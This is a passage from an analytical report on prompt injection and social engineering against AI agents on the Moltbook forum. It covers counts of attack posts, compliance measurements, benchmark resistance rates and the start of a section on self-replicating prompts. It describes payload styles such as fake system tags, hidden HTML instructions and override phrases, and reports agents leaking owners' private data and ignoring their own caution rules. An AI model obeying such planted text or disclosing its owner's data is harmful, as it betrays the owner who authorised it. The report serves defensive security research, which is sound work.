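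OpenAI's models had a leakage rate of 45.30%, compared with 19.95% on CIMemories, an existing test that uses single prompts. Telling the agent to protect private information helped some models far more than others, cutting GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482 but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. The overall rate remained above 37.8%.

These numbers need some caution. Priyanshu and colleagues call them an upper bound because the model that judged the posts makes mistakes. The owner's profile was also in every agent's prompt, so no agent had to open a file to find it, though OpenClaw loads its USER.md file in much the same way. More importantly, the paper doesn't break the results down by level, so it doesn't show how much the planted posts added. It also doesn't explain why leakage was so much higher than the 2% in the live simulation. The planted posts may be part of the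 reason, or the two rates may measure different things.

None of this is prompt injection, because nobody planted an instruction. The live simulation had no attacker, and its agents overshared. An adversary planted posts in the frozen forum, but they contained no instructions. The adversary used invented authors and inflated votes to deceive the agents, which fits what Boots calls synthetic social engineering. Boots defines this as deliberately deceptive communication that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues and leads it away from what its owner authorized.

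A question is harder to classify. A post that asks readers which city their owners live in is still a request, even without an imperative verb. An owner who connects an agent to a forum presumably accepts that it will answer ordinary questions there, but not that it will reveal the owner's address or passwords. A request for those is an injection even if its author is only curious, because the owner never authorized the agent to answer it.

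Attackers can also combine the two methods. In Boots, an adversarial agent asked another agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, to take an action its user had not approved. Reminding the second agent that it had already agreed to help raised its rate of unauthorized requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. Both versions were injections, with the same earlier agreement, action and permissions.

A model that resists social engineering may be weak against prompt injection, or the reverse. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) added injections to social engineering scams. On its measure of vulnerability, GPT-6 rose from 16.9% to 42.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. The paper suggests that spotting the injection made Opus more cautious. Most models lost less money once the injection was added, because they either quickly paid a small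 amount or refused, and the longer scam never developed.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* distinguishes "coercive" injections, which use the language of overrides and system alerts, from "exploitative" ones, which blend into the expected material, such as false payment details in a bill. Filters can search for the wording of coercive injections, including the payload in Zenity Labs' case, but exploitative ones are much harder to find. A friendly thread in which everyone talks about their humans contains no instruction to detect.

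Such threads can still help an attacker choose a payload. Okta's *Agents run amok* describes an agent that said in its introduction on Moltbook that it could control its owner's smart home and read the owner's calendar. Nobody had ordered it to say so, and it may have made the claim up. If the claim was true, any reader would know which commands to try. Okta gives the example of a post that tells the agent to turn off the lights and turn up the heat.

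## How many injection attempts have been found on Moltbook

Published counts of attacks on Moltbook range from a few hundred posts to well over a hundred thousand posts and comments. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each team counted, though attackers were also more active in some weeks than in others.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is the publication of a payload in a post or comment, even if no agent reads it. Compliance means an agent follows the payload's instructions, and compromise means the owner is harmed or the agent's files change as a result. The studies below counted attempts, so their figures don't show how often attacks worked.

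Some posts are hard to classify. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a post with instructions hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. Whoever posted it wanted agents to reply with a code word and their names, apparently only to test which ones would obey. This is still an injection attempt, because the agents' owners hadn't given the instructions.

The paper also gives "The Scoreboard is Fake" as an example of prompt injection. This post described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it. It was a reckless bug report, and would be an injection only if it told readers to run the code. Posts that urge agents to free themselves from humans are harder to classify. When such a post doesn't call for a specific action, nobody could check whether an agent complied, and "social engineering" describes it better.

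The count also depends on whether the unit is posts, distinct texts or attackers. If one person posts the same payload a thousand times, that makes a thousand posts but only one text and one attacker. The number of posts bears on how often agents encounter payloads, but not on how many people are attempting injections.

### The main counts

The first count appeared on January 31, 2026, in the week Moltbook opened. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian institute Simula, reported finding instructions aimed at the agents reading them in 506 of 19,802 posts, or 2.6%. They collected the posts, written by 8,827 agents, from January 28 to 31 using the Moltbook Observatory, a program they built that repeatedly asks the site for its newest posts and stores them.

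They also found 28 comments containing ready-made commands to the site and 21 matches for manipulative language. One account, named after Adolf Hitler, was responsible for 17 of the 28 and 18 of the 21. The abstract Simula published with the report concludes that such manipulation is "both effective and scalable". The data can't show that it was effective, because they don't record what readers did next.

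The sample covered about 45% of the posts Moltbook then claimed to have, but only 2,812 of its 232,813 comments, or 1.2%. This gap is serious because Permiso's agent Rufio received its injections as replies. The report's appendix covers the scoring of sentiment and spam, but not the rule used to select the 506 posts.

*Agents in the Wild* searched the Observatory's data up to February 5, including comments, for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack. It reports 15,915 attack instances. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection" (text with commands for a website's programming interface), 31.9% were social engineering, and 3.7%, or about 590, were prompt injection.

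The 3.7% figure is easy to misread because a post telling readers to send a prepared upvote request is an indirect prompt injection, whatever label a detector gives it. Some of the roughly 9,800 API matches therefore belong with the 590, while others may be harmless technical talk. The data could contain anywhere from about 600 to 10,400 injections, depending on how many of the API matches are injections.

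*When Agents Talk* reports that 41,793 (18.28%) of the 228,684 posts that 10a Labs collected from January 28 to February 13 were harmful. Most of those, 29,449, were labelled "manipulative", which includes flattery and appeals to fear, and the company admits that it may have overused this label. Another 8,453 were toxic, and 3,378, or 1.48% of the sample, were malicious. Even the malicious total is not a count of injections, because the largest clusters were a trading-signal scam, misinformation about the collapse of civilization, and links to cryptocurrency scams, all of which could be aimed at people rather than agents.

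The count covering the longest period also comes from Simula's team. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) searched 2,615,098 posts from January 27 to April 14 for 11 patterns and flagged 9,247 posts (0.35%) from 1,746 agents.

*Form Without Function* reports by far the largest total, 179,136 "malicious" posts and comments, or 7.2% of those it studied. Two people labelled 44,376 posts by hand, and each of about 2.5 million other posts and comments then received the label of the hand-labelled group it most resembled. The paper's definition of "malicious" is almost the same as 10a Labs', but the share is nearly five times as high. Promotional posts about tokens may account for much of the difference, since almost half of all items on economic topics were labelled malicious.

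| Source | Period (2026) | Sample | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | Jan 28–31 | 19,802 posts | Rule not given | 506 injection posts (2.6%) |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Jan 28–Feb 5 | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | Text patterns | 15,915 attack instances, about 590 of them labelled prompt injection |
| *When Agents Talk* | Jan 28–Feb 13 | 228,684 posts | Language model, with human review | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%) |
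| *Form Without Function* | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | Similarity to hand-labelled posts | 179,136 malicious items (7.2%) |
| Gautam and colleagues | Jan 27–Apr 14 | 2,615,098 posts | 11 text patterns | 9,247 injection posts (0.35%) |

People sometimes also cite a wider measure from *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), which used a word list to mark 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing". The similarity to 10a Labs' 18.28% is a coincidence. The word list picks up any post containing instructions, which could include steps for backing up a folder.

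### What moves the numbers

Text patterns are easy to run, and anyone can rerun them, but they match wording and can't detect intent. The 11 patterns that Gautam and colleagues published include phrases addressed to agents reading the post, fake system tags, wording that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the ordinary command for sending data to a website. An agent asking why its own request to Moltbook failed might well quote that command, and its harmless post would match.

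When attacks are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged posts. If the patterns wrongly flagged one harmless post in 500, they would produce about 5,200 false alarms in 2.6 million posts, more than half of the 9,247 flagged. The real error rate could be lower or higher, and the team says it has not formally measured how many flagged posts are real attempts or how many attempts the patterns miss.

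Counts based on the patterns described above can miss some injection attempts. The Morse code message behind the Bankrbot theft would have matched none of those patterns, and neither would a polite question about an owner's home address.

Small changes to the patterns also affect the count. *Agents in the Wild* reports a second scan of the same posts and comments, made to look for leaks, which found 5,105 "agent manipulation attempts" by 1,605 agents. This scan matched phrases that tell a model to ignore or override its instructions. The main detector labelled about 590 instances as prompt injection and counted manipulation separately, in one of four categories that together made up under 3% of all instances. The two sets of patterns, written by the same team, thus gave counts that differ by a factor of at least five.

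Posts about injection are another source of error, because a warning that quotes a payload matches the same patterns as the payload. The paper counted 1,676 mentions of prompt injection, nearly three times the number of instances it labelled as injection. Security is a popular subject on Moltbook, and supply-chain security, which covers malicious skills, was the third-largest topic among the busiest threads 10a Labs examined. Human review is the best remedy, but the specialist who checked the posts 10a Labs' model had labelled malicious could not catch attacks the model had put in other categories.

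The share of posts flagged as injections also depends on how much else is on the site. Between the two Simula counts, it fell from 2.6% to 0.35%, while the daily number of flagged posts fell much less, from about 169 to 119. Moltbook had filled up with other material in the meantime, and 64.1% of the posts in the longer archive matched patterns for cryptocurrency. Excluding those posts would raise the share of injections to just under 1% at most.

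Moltbook's early days were also unusual. *Agents in the Wild* found that attacks made up about 20% of content on the second day and soon settled at around 4%. Moltbook restarted on February 3 after the January 31 security breach, according to *The Moltbook Illusion*, so samples from that week may have gaps. Gautam's team estimates that its program collected fewer than 10% of new posts on February 9, the busiest day in the longer archive.

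### Two floods on January 31

One person can shift a count considerably. 10a Labs identified two campaigns that ran on January 31 through the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which the company thinks a single operator probably controlled. Together the campaigns produced 7,179 posts, or about 17% of everything *When Agents Talk* classes as harmful.

The first campaign consisted of 5,295 copies of a slogan that offered votes in return for votes and called for an end to humans. Of these, 4,999 appeared within one minute, at 16:06 UTC. The slogan is spam with only a weak request, since it didn't order readers to take a particular action.

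The second campaign was plainly injection. Its 1,884 posts contained fake system tags followed by imitation commands to upvote posts and follow accounts. It began at 16:33 with 1,018 posts in one minute, continued with four smaller bursts, and ended shortly after 20:00.

The first Simula count covers January 31, yet this one campaign is 3.7 times as large as that count's total of 506. Riegler and Gautam call thehackerman the main offender, but they found only 60 posts by the account, 59 of them duplicates. Those posts also asked for upvotes and asked readers to follow Hackerclaw, so they almost certainly belong to the same campaign.

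Riegler and Gautam dated their report January 31, so the Observatory may have caught so few because they stopped collecting before the later bursts. The program also requested 50 posts every two minutes by default. If it already did so in January, it would have missed most of a burst of 1,018 posts in one minute.

If the Observatory had caught the whole campaign, its count would have risen to 2,330 of 21,626 posts, or 10.8%. If it had counted the campaign as a single attempt, the share would have been 2.3%. One operator with a script can therefore make injection attempts look more than four times as common.

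The flood also seems to be missing from 10a Labs' figure for malicious posts. The flood's 1,884 posts would make up more than half of the malicious group, but the largest cluster there holds only 6.13%, or about 207 posts. Unless the company removed duplicates before clustering, its model probably classed the flood as manipulative. Counting those posts as malicious would raise the malicious share from 1.48% to 2.3%.

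Post counts exaggerate the exposure from such a flood. An agent that fetched the 15 newest posts during the burst got only 15 of the 1,018 copies of the payload. At that week's average pace, ordinary posts would have pushed the last copies off the list within about 75 seconds, so copies stayed on the list for a little over two minutes in total. If the operator had spaced the same posts evenly, at least one could have been on the list for most of a day.

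### Counting attackers

Permiso counted accounts instead of posts and listed eight, ranked by severity. The two it rates as critical combined prompt injection with financial deception and used the same Ethereum wallet, which suggests one owner. Another invented statistics for an "Agent Trust Index" to seem authoritative, and a fourth tried to get agents to fetch a skill file from its server. The account using Sam Altman's name, which had told Rufio to delete itself, also tried to get agents to alter their SOUL.md files.

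Permiso gives no sample size and no total. It calls injection "endemic" on Moltbook and says Rufio was still reporting new cases every few hours, but Permiso sells security products and had set Rufio up specifically to look for threats. Its list is still evidence that several unrelated people were attacking agents in different ways, which is harder to learn from a set of flagged posts.

Other data also point to a few very active accounts. In *Form Without Function*, the top ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of the content labeled toxic, manipulative or malicious. *Agents in the Wild* found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, among 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of its total. The biggest operation posted one token-minting text 2,411 times under 136 names. Those posts are not injection attempts, but they show why a count of distinct account names may also overstate the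 number of attackers.

In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the two most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

### Do attack posts get six times the engagement?

The claim that Moltbook rewards attackers comes from *Agents in the Wild*, which found that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts (the source of the "6×" figure). Attack posts received an average of 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for other posts, only about twice as many.

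A mean is a poor summary of the votes because a small share of posts held most of them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts had 96.64% of all upvotes. Four posts that *Agents in the Wild* lists as social engineering attacks scored 730,718, 730,708, 719,000 and 585,886 points, a total of 2,766,312.

They cannot all belong to the group whose mean was 309.3. The paper doesn't say how many attack posts there were, but its other averages imply a number. It gives a mean score of 34.3 for 76,359 posts with cryptocurrency terms and 96.3 for the rest, which makes about 61.9 for all 137,485 posts. If f is the share of attack posts, then

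309.3 × f + 51.3 × (1 − f) = 61.9

and f is about 4.1%, or some 5,600 posts. At 309.3 points each, they had about 1.7 million points in total, a million fewer than the four top posts alone. At most two of the four can be in the group.

How many are in it changes the result completely. The next table leaves all four posts out of both groups and shows what remains.

| How many of the four the attack group had included | Mean of remaining attack posts | Mean of remaining other posts | Ratio |
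|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 30 | About 10 |
| One | 180–205 | 35–36 | 5 to 6 |
| Two | 50–78 | 40–41 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The advantage of an ordinary attack post could therefore be tenfold or close to zero. The median for each group would show which, but the paper doesn't report it.

A more basic problem is that the votes are not credible. The dataset contains 27,269 agents, and no more than 10,037 were active in any 24 hours. A score of 730,718 would need about 27 times as many voters as there are agents in the data. Accounts that never posted might have voted, since Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registrations, but it is much more likely that someone inflated the totals. "The Scoreboard is Fake" explained how, with code that sent 50 vote requests at once to exploit a flaw in how the site processed simultaneous votes.

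Three of the four posts also came from the second, third and fourth most active accounts on the site. Together, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan wrote 65,127 comments, nearly 19% of those in the dataset, but only 151 posts. Accounts that comment this much could easily have been inflating scores as well, though nobody has shown that they did.

Later data give more reason to doubt the early scores. An anti-human manifesto by an account called "evil" had 65,306 upvotes in Riegler and Gautam's report and a score of 190 in *Agents in the Wild*, which used data only a few days newer. By mid-April, the highest score in the archive kept by Gautam and colleagues was 8,014. *Form Without Function* counted 3,156,630 upvotes across its 1.3 million posts, only slightly more than the reported total for the top four posts alone. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports about three votes per post across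 4.2 million posts. Moltbook may have corrected the scores or removed the posts.

Riegler and Gautam suspected vote manipulation when they published the early scores. *Agents in the Wild* instead cites the scores as evidence that Moltbook's ranking "actively amplifies adversarial content". Fake votes can push a post up the "hot" list, but they don't show that agents liked or obeyed it.

### Why 572 strings are not 572 leaked keys

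*Agents in the Wild* reports 25,376 "potential security issues" from its leak scan, including 572 matches for API key patterns, posted by 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

A match shows only that a string has the right format. The string could be a placeholder in a set of instructions or a key that its owner has already cancelled. It could also be a fake that a language model made up or that someone planted as bait, like the private key in Zenity Labs' wallet case. One of the malicious posts that 10a Labs quotes offered free access to a Claude model and supplied a dummy key as bait. A count of matches may also include the same string many times.

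*Form Without Function* searched for keys and tokens from specific services, such as Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub and Stripe, along with private keys and some general formats. It found 47 matches, 38 of them distinct, in a corpus with many times as many posts and comments as the leak scan's. Most of the difference between 572 and 47 therefore probably comes from the leak scan's looser patterns. The researchers also tested the strings, which the leak scan had not done. Where they could, they used the key to contact its service, but they confirmed no working keys. Some strings were already several days old, so their owners may have cancelled them before the test, and the researchers often could not tell which service to try for strings in general formats.

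The rest of the 25,376 matches also need careful interpretation. The scan found 6,128 references to system prompts, but these include mere mentions of SOUL.md, which agents often bring up when they talk about themselves. One account produced 8,118 matches, nearly a third of the total, mostly IP addresses, internal web addresses and settings. *Agents in the Wild* suggests that a few operators were running automated tools to extract credentials, but it doesn't show that the tools obtained any.

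The confirmed exposure of keys on Moltbook came from a flaw in the site's own database. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, the flaw, which Wiz discovered, exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and an attacker could have collected them without posting anything.

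## How often agents obey what they read

Moltbook's public data include posts, comments and votes, but not what agents do on their owners' machines after reading them. Researchers have therefore estimated compliance indirectly, by counting visits to a planted link, classifying replies to malicious posts or testing models in a laboratory.

### Between reading and harm

An injection can fail at several points. Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, put a unique marker in injected text and tracked it through 950 runs with five leading models. They recorded whether the model received the marker, whether the marker survived in stored material, whether it reached another agent and whether an agent acted on it. Every model received the text, and the models differed only at later stages. A test that reports only the last stage can't show whether the model refused the injected text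 or the text was lost earlier.

An agent that obeys an injected instruction may still do no harm. For example, an agent with no wallet might try to send a payment, but the transfer would fail and its owner would lose nothing.

An agent complies when it takes the requested action, whatever reasons it gives. An agent that opens a suspicious link to check whether it is safe has still complied, but one that replies "done" without acting has not. Upvotes are harder to judge because the agent might have upvoted the post without being asked.

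### Zenity Labs' campaign

The largest field measurement comes from the campaign Zenity Labs ran in February 2026. The team wanted to learn how many agents were active on Moltbook, where they were running and whether posts alone could steer them. It published posts with a harmless link to its own website, which logged every visitor's IP address.

The team wrote the first post by hand. It drew five upvotes, several comments and the first visits, but a modified version drew no votes or comments. The new wording might have been worse, or a few active agents might have happened to see the first post. The team then moved to a laboratory to separate the effect of wording from luck.

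The researchers saved copies of Moltbook's list of newest posts, replaced one post with their own text and had test agents fetch the copy, so that every agent would receive the test post. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The researchers recorded whether the agents ignored the post, voted, commented or opened the link.

The agents mostly ignored overt commands, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Text that read as ordinary discussion worked better. Zenity Labs doesn't give the number of trials or any success rates, so the test doesn't show how often any model complied.

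Several counts of injection attempts on Moltbook come from searches for the overt style that the test agents mostly ignored, so they may miss many of the payloads most likely to work.

For the live campaign, the team got around Moltbook's posting limits by using several accounts and software that wrote a different post each time. The accounts also upvoted the team's own posts. One post had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team, and 19 comments from others. In under a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72.

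### What the visits can show

The campaign is good evidence that strangers' posts can lead agents around the world to contact a server the poster chose. It is much weaker evidence of how many agents did so, or of how many would have done something more harmful.

The number of addresses can differ from the number of agents. The thirteen agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* all ran on one rented server, so Zenity Labs would probably have counted one address if all of them had opened the link. A laptop that moves between home and an office could count twice. The country recorded for an address may also be the rented server's, not the owner's. People can read Moltbook too, and Zenity Labs doesn't explain how it excluded human visitors or search engines that followed the link. Its results treat each address as an agent, but its conclusion mentions only "hundreds"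 of agents.

The number of agents that read the posts is also unknown. The usual measure of compliance is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent followed the payload's instructions. A thousand visitors would mean a rate of 50% if 2,000 agents read the posts, but 1% if 100,000 did. Moltbook's agent totals don't measure how many fetched the posts. The visitors would make up 0.07% of the 1.5 million agents it claimed in early February, but 10% of the 10,037 active in the busiest 24 hours of its first days.

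Opening a link is also a mild form of compliance. The request reveals the agent's address but no private data, unless the agent adds some. Many owners would expect an agent on a forum to open links, and the most successful posts read like discussion, so some agents may have opened the link as a curious person would, rather than because they took the post as an order. Fewer agents would probably have sent a password or run a command, but the share is unknown.

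The click can still matter, because the page it opens gives an attacker a second chance to plant instructions, on a site where Moltbook's rules don't apply.

Zenity Labs also noticed other accounts publishing variations of its posts. If any of these included the link, some of the visits came from posts the team didn't write.

### What agents write in reply

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the replies to posts that their detector had flagged as attacks. Of these replies, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings or reports, and 17.0% engaged with the post philosophically, as an interesting topic for discussion. The remaining 70% or so fell into none of these groups.

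The 4.9% figure describes only what agents wrote in their replies, so it is not an attack success rate. It leaves out any agent that obeyed a payload without replying, and an agent that replied enthusiastically may have done nothing else.

Copied comments are another problem. The paper reports that 51.2% of all comments were exact duplicates of templates, and that one contemplative text from an account called botcrong appeared 10,637 times. If many of those copies appeared under attack posts, a single script would account for part of the philosophical engagement, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

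Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training that makes agents thoughtful conversationalists also makes them more susceptible to attacks framed as philosophy. The replies don't establish this, because some of the flagged posts were manifestos that called for no particular action. A philosophical reply to such a post is normal and doesn't show that the agent would have obeyed a request.

The test post with a hidden HTML comment asking agents to reply with a code word comes closer to measuring compliance. An agent would be very unlikely to write that word by chance, so the first reply containing it would be good evidence that an agent had received the hidden text and obeyed it. Later replies would be weaker evidence, because agents could copy the word from earlier ones. The paper doesn't report how many agents replied with the code word, and calculating a success rate would again require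 knowing how many agents read the post.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute examined whether agents warn each other about risky instructions. They sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Phrases such as "good idea" counted as endorsement, and words such as "unsafe" or "risky" counted as "norm enforcement", their term for warnings and discouragement. Most comments fitted neither group or were off-topic. Endorsement was more common than warning overall, but posts with "action-inducing" language drew a larger share of warnings and slightly less endorsement than other posts. Insults were rare under both kinds of post.

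Manik and Wang interpret this as a basic form of social regulation. That may be right, but their word list also picks up ordinary technical posts, and readers of those posts probably write "risky" more often even when they aren't objecting. The difference could therefore come partly from the posts' subject matter. The sample has only about one comment for every seven posts, so most of the posts have no comment that could contain a warning. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't see whether any agent carried out an instruction.

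### Telling an agent to be careful

Owners can write rules against injection into an agent's configuration files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* came close to testing whether this helps. Four of its agents had extra rules in AGENTS.md. Two had full autonomy to post and act. The other two were told to be cautious, which included checking each post for accuracy and safety, withdrawing if another agent asked for something unusual, and not following instructions embedded in other agents' posts. One agent in each pair kept a memory between sessions. All four, and a control agent with OpenClaw's default rules, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

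| Rules | Memory | Average words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | 93.15 | 5.33 | 11 |
| Cautious | Yes | 84.50 | 4.95 | 4 |
| Full autonomy | No | 66.24 | 5.05 | 5 |
| Full autonomy | Yes | 88.99 | 18.56 | 8 |
| OpenClaw's default | Yes | 91.93 | 7.81 | 8 |

The study measured style and range of topics, not whether agents obeyed injected instructions. Nobody planted an injection and compared the cautious agents with the others, so the table can't show whether the rule about embedded instructions worked.

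The study offers a hint about how closely agents follow written rules. The cautious agents were told to prefer short replies, yet they averaged 89 words, compared with 78 for the autonomous agents. They were also told not to join new communities without careful consideration, but one of them was active in eleven, more than any other agent in the study. With only one agent for each combination and one week of data, chance could explain both results. The shared HEARTBEAT.md file could also explain them, because it instructed every agent to comment on posts in each session, whatever its other rules.

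Other written instructions had a strong effect. One agent's SOUL.md file told it to prefer a single precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions. The agent averaged 9.3 words and asked none. Models may follow a flat prohibition, such as the rule against obeying other agents' posts, more easily than advice to be careful. But no one on Moltbook was trying to make that agent ask questions, whereas an attacker designs a payload to get around the rule against obeying posts.

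### How well current models resist

Testers measure resistance directly by giving a model a task and tools, hiding a payload in the material it reads, and counting how often the model carries it out. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gathers attacks by running public contests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one contest 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was compromised at least once. The contestants also had to keep the user from noticing, which would be easier on Moltbook because owners rarely see what their agents do on a heartbeat. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

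Anthropic has used a Gray Swan benchmark to compare its models with its competitors'. TechFeed describes the benchmark as 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and using a computer's graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July.

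Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, provides newer independent results and includes models released in November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the injection figures. In both tests, the main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds.

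| Model | Test | One attack | Within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 system card | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 5 system card | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 system card | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 system card | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Opus 5 system card | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Opus 5 system card | Not given | 20.0% |
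| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Hazard Tracker | Not given | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Hazard Tracker | Not given | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hazard Tracker | Not given | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Hazard Tracker | Not given | 94.3% |

The two sets of results probably aren't comparable. The tracker ranked the two Gemini models first, with Claude models close behind, but Opus 5's 2.0% in the system card is lower than either Gemini figure. The attacks or the settings may have differed.

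The gap between the best and worst models is much larger than any such difference. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. However, it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model did worst on injection.

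TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Direct attacks in the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's figures in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) work out to failure rates of 2.87% for indirect attacks and 0.01% for direct ones. GPT-6 Sol is therefore still more vulnerable to attacks in outside material, which includes everything on a feed, than to attacks in the chat.

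A model's ranking in these tests also depends partly on who chose the attacks. Sol had the highest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's test, but it was the most robust of them in the results Anthropic published.

### Fixed attacks and persistent attackers

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks tests a model only against those attacks, but an attacker can keep changing the payload until something works. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts its attempts succeeded on 7.03% of single tries, according to VentureBeat, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%.

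Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes the same pattern in small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training.

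Attack success also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports, but when it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% per scenario would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 129. Anthropic's safeguards are also part of its own products, so an OpenClaw agent that calls the same model may run without them. Nobody has published a comparable test of agents reading a social feed.

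OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which is one reason the company trained an automated attacker. TechFeed says the Gray Swan benchmark replaced an earlier one that Claude models had nearly saturated. Falling rates from year to year may therefore reflect better models, tests that have become too easy, or both.

Security vendors have the opposite incentive. PromptArmor, which sells protection against AI risks, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark achieves higher attack success rates than others on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% success rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

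### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If 10,000 agents on a forum read a single post with a payload that works 1% of the time, about 100 of them comply.

Each agent also reads many posts. If a payload succeeds with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of k payloads succeeds is

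1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Measured results rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts on that older model:

| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The attempts are evidently not independent. In some situations an attack succeeds almost at once, while in others nearly every attempt fails. Repetition still increased the attacker's chance of success more than thirteenfold between the first attempt and the hundredth.

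An agent on Moltbook can encounter 15 payloads quickly. In *Behavioral Determinants*, each agent's checklist required it to fetch the 25 newest posts every session, or up to 10,000 posts over the week-long study. If 0.35% of those posts contained injections, the share Gautam and colleagues flagged, an agent would fetch about 35 payloads a week, or 15 in three days. An agent that checked every four hours would take about four weeks to fetch 15. Both estimates depend on the accuracy of the 0.35% figure.

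If 1,000 agents each read 15 payloads as strong as those in the benchmark, the rates in Anthropic's system card imply that about 20 would comply if all ran on Claude Opus 5, and about 200 if all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 900 ran on Opus 5 and 100 on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the expected total would be 112, including 94 of the 100 on Nemotron, a difference between models that an average across all agents would hide.

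Most payloads on Moltbook are probably less effective than attacks that a testing company selected because they work widely, so these totals are likely too high for an ordinary week. They are also averages. Agents running on the same model and software are likely to fail on the same text, so a typical payload might affect none of the 1,000 while an unusually good one affects hundreds.

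## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

A payload that only makes an agent open a link or reveal a password affects just the agents that read the attacker's post. Some payloads also include an instruction to publish the payload again, which spreads it to agents that never saw the original. Two research teams built and tested such payloads in 2024, more than a year before Moltbook opened.

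### Compliance, copying and delivery

A self-replicating prompt is a payload that makes the agent reading it pass it on. It replicates only if the agent acts on the payload (compliance), the agent's output contains the payload or an equivalent (copying), and that output reaches another agent (delivery). Each transfer of the payload from an infected agent to another is a hop.

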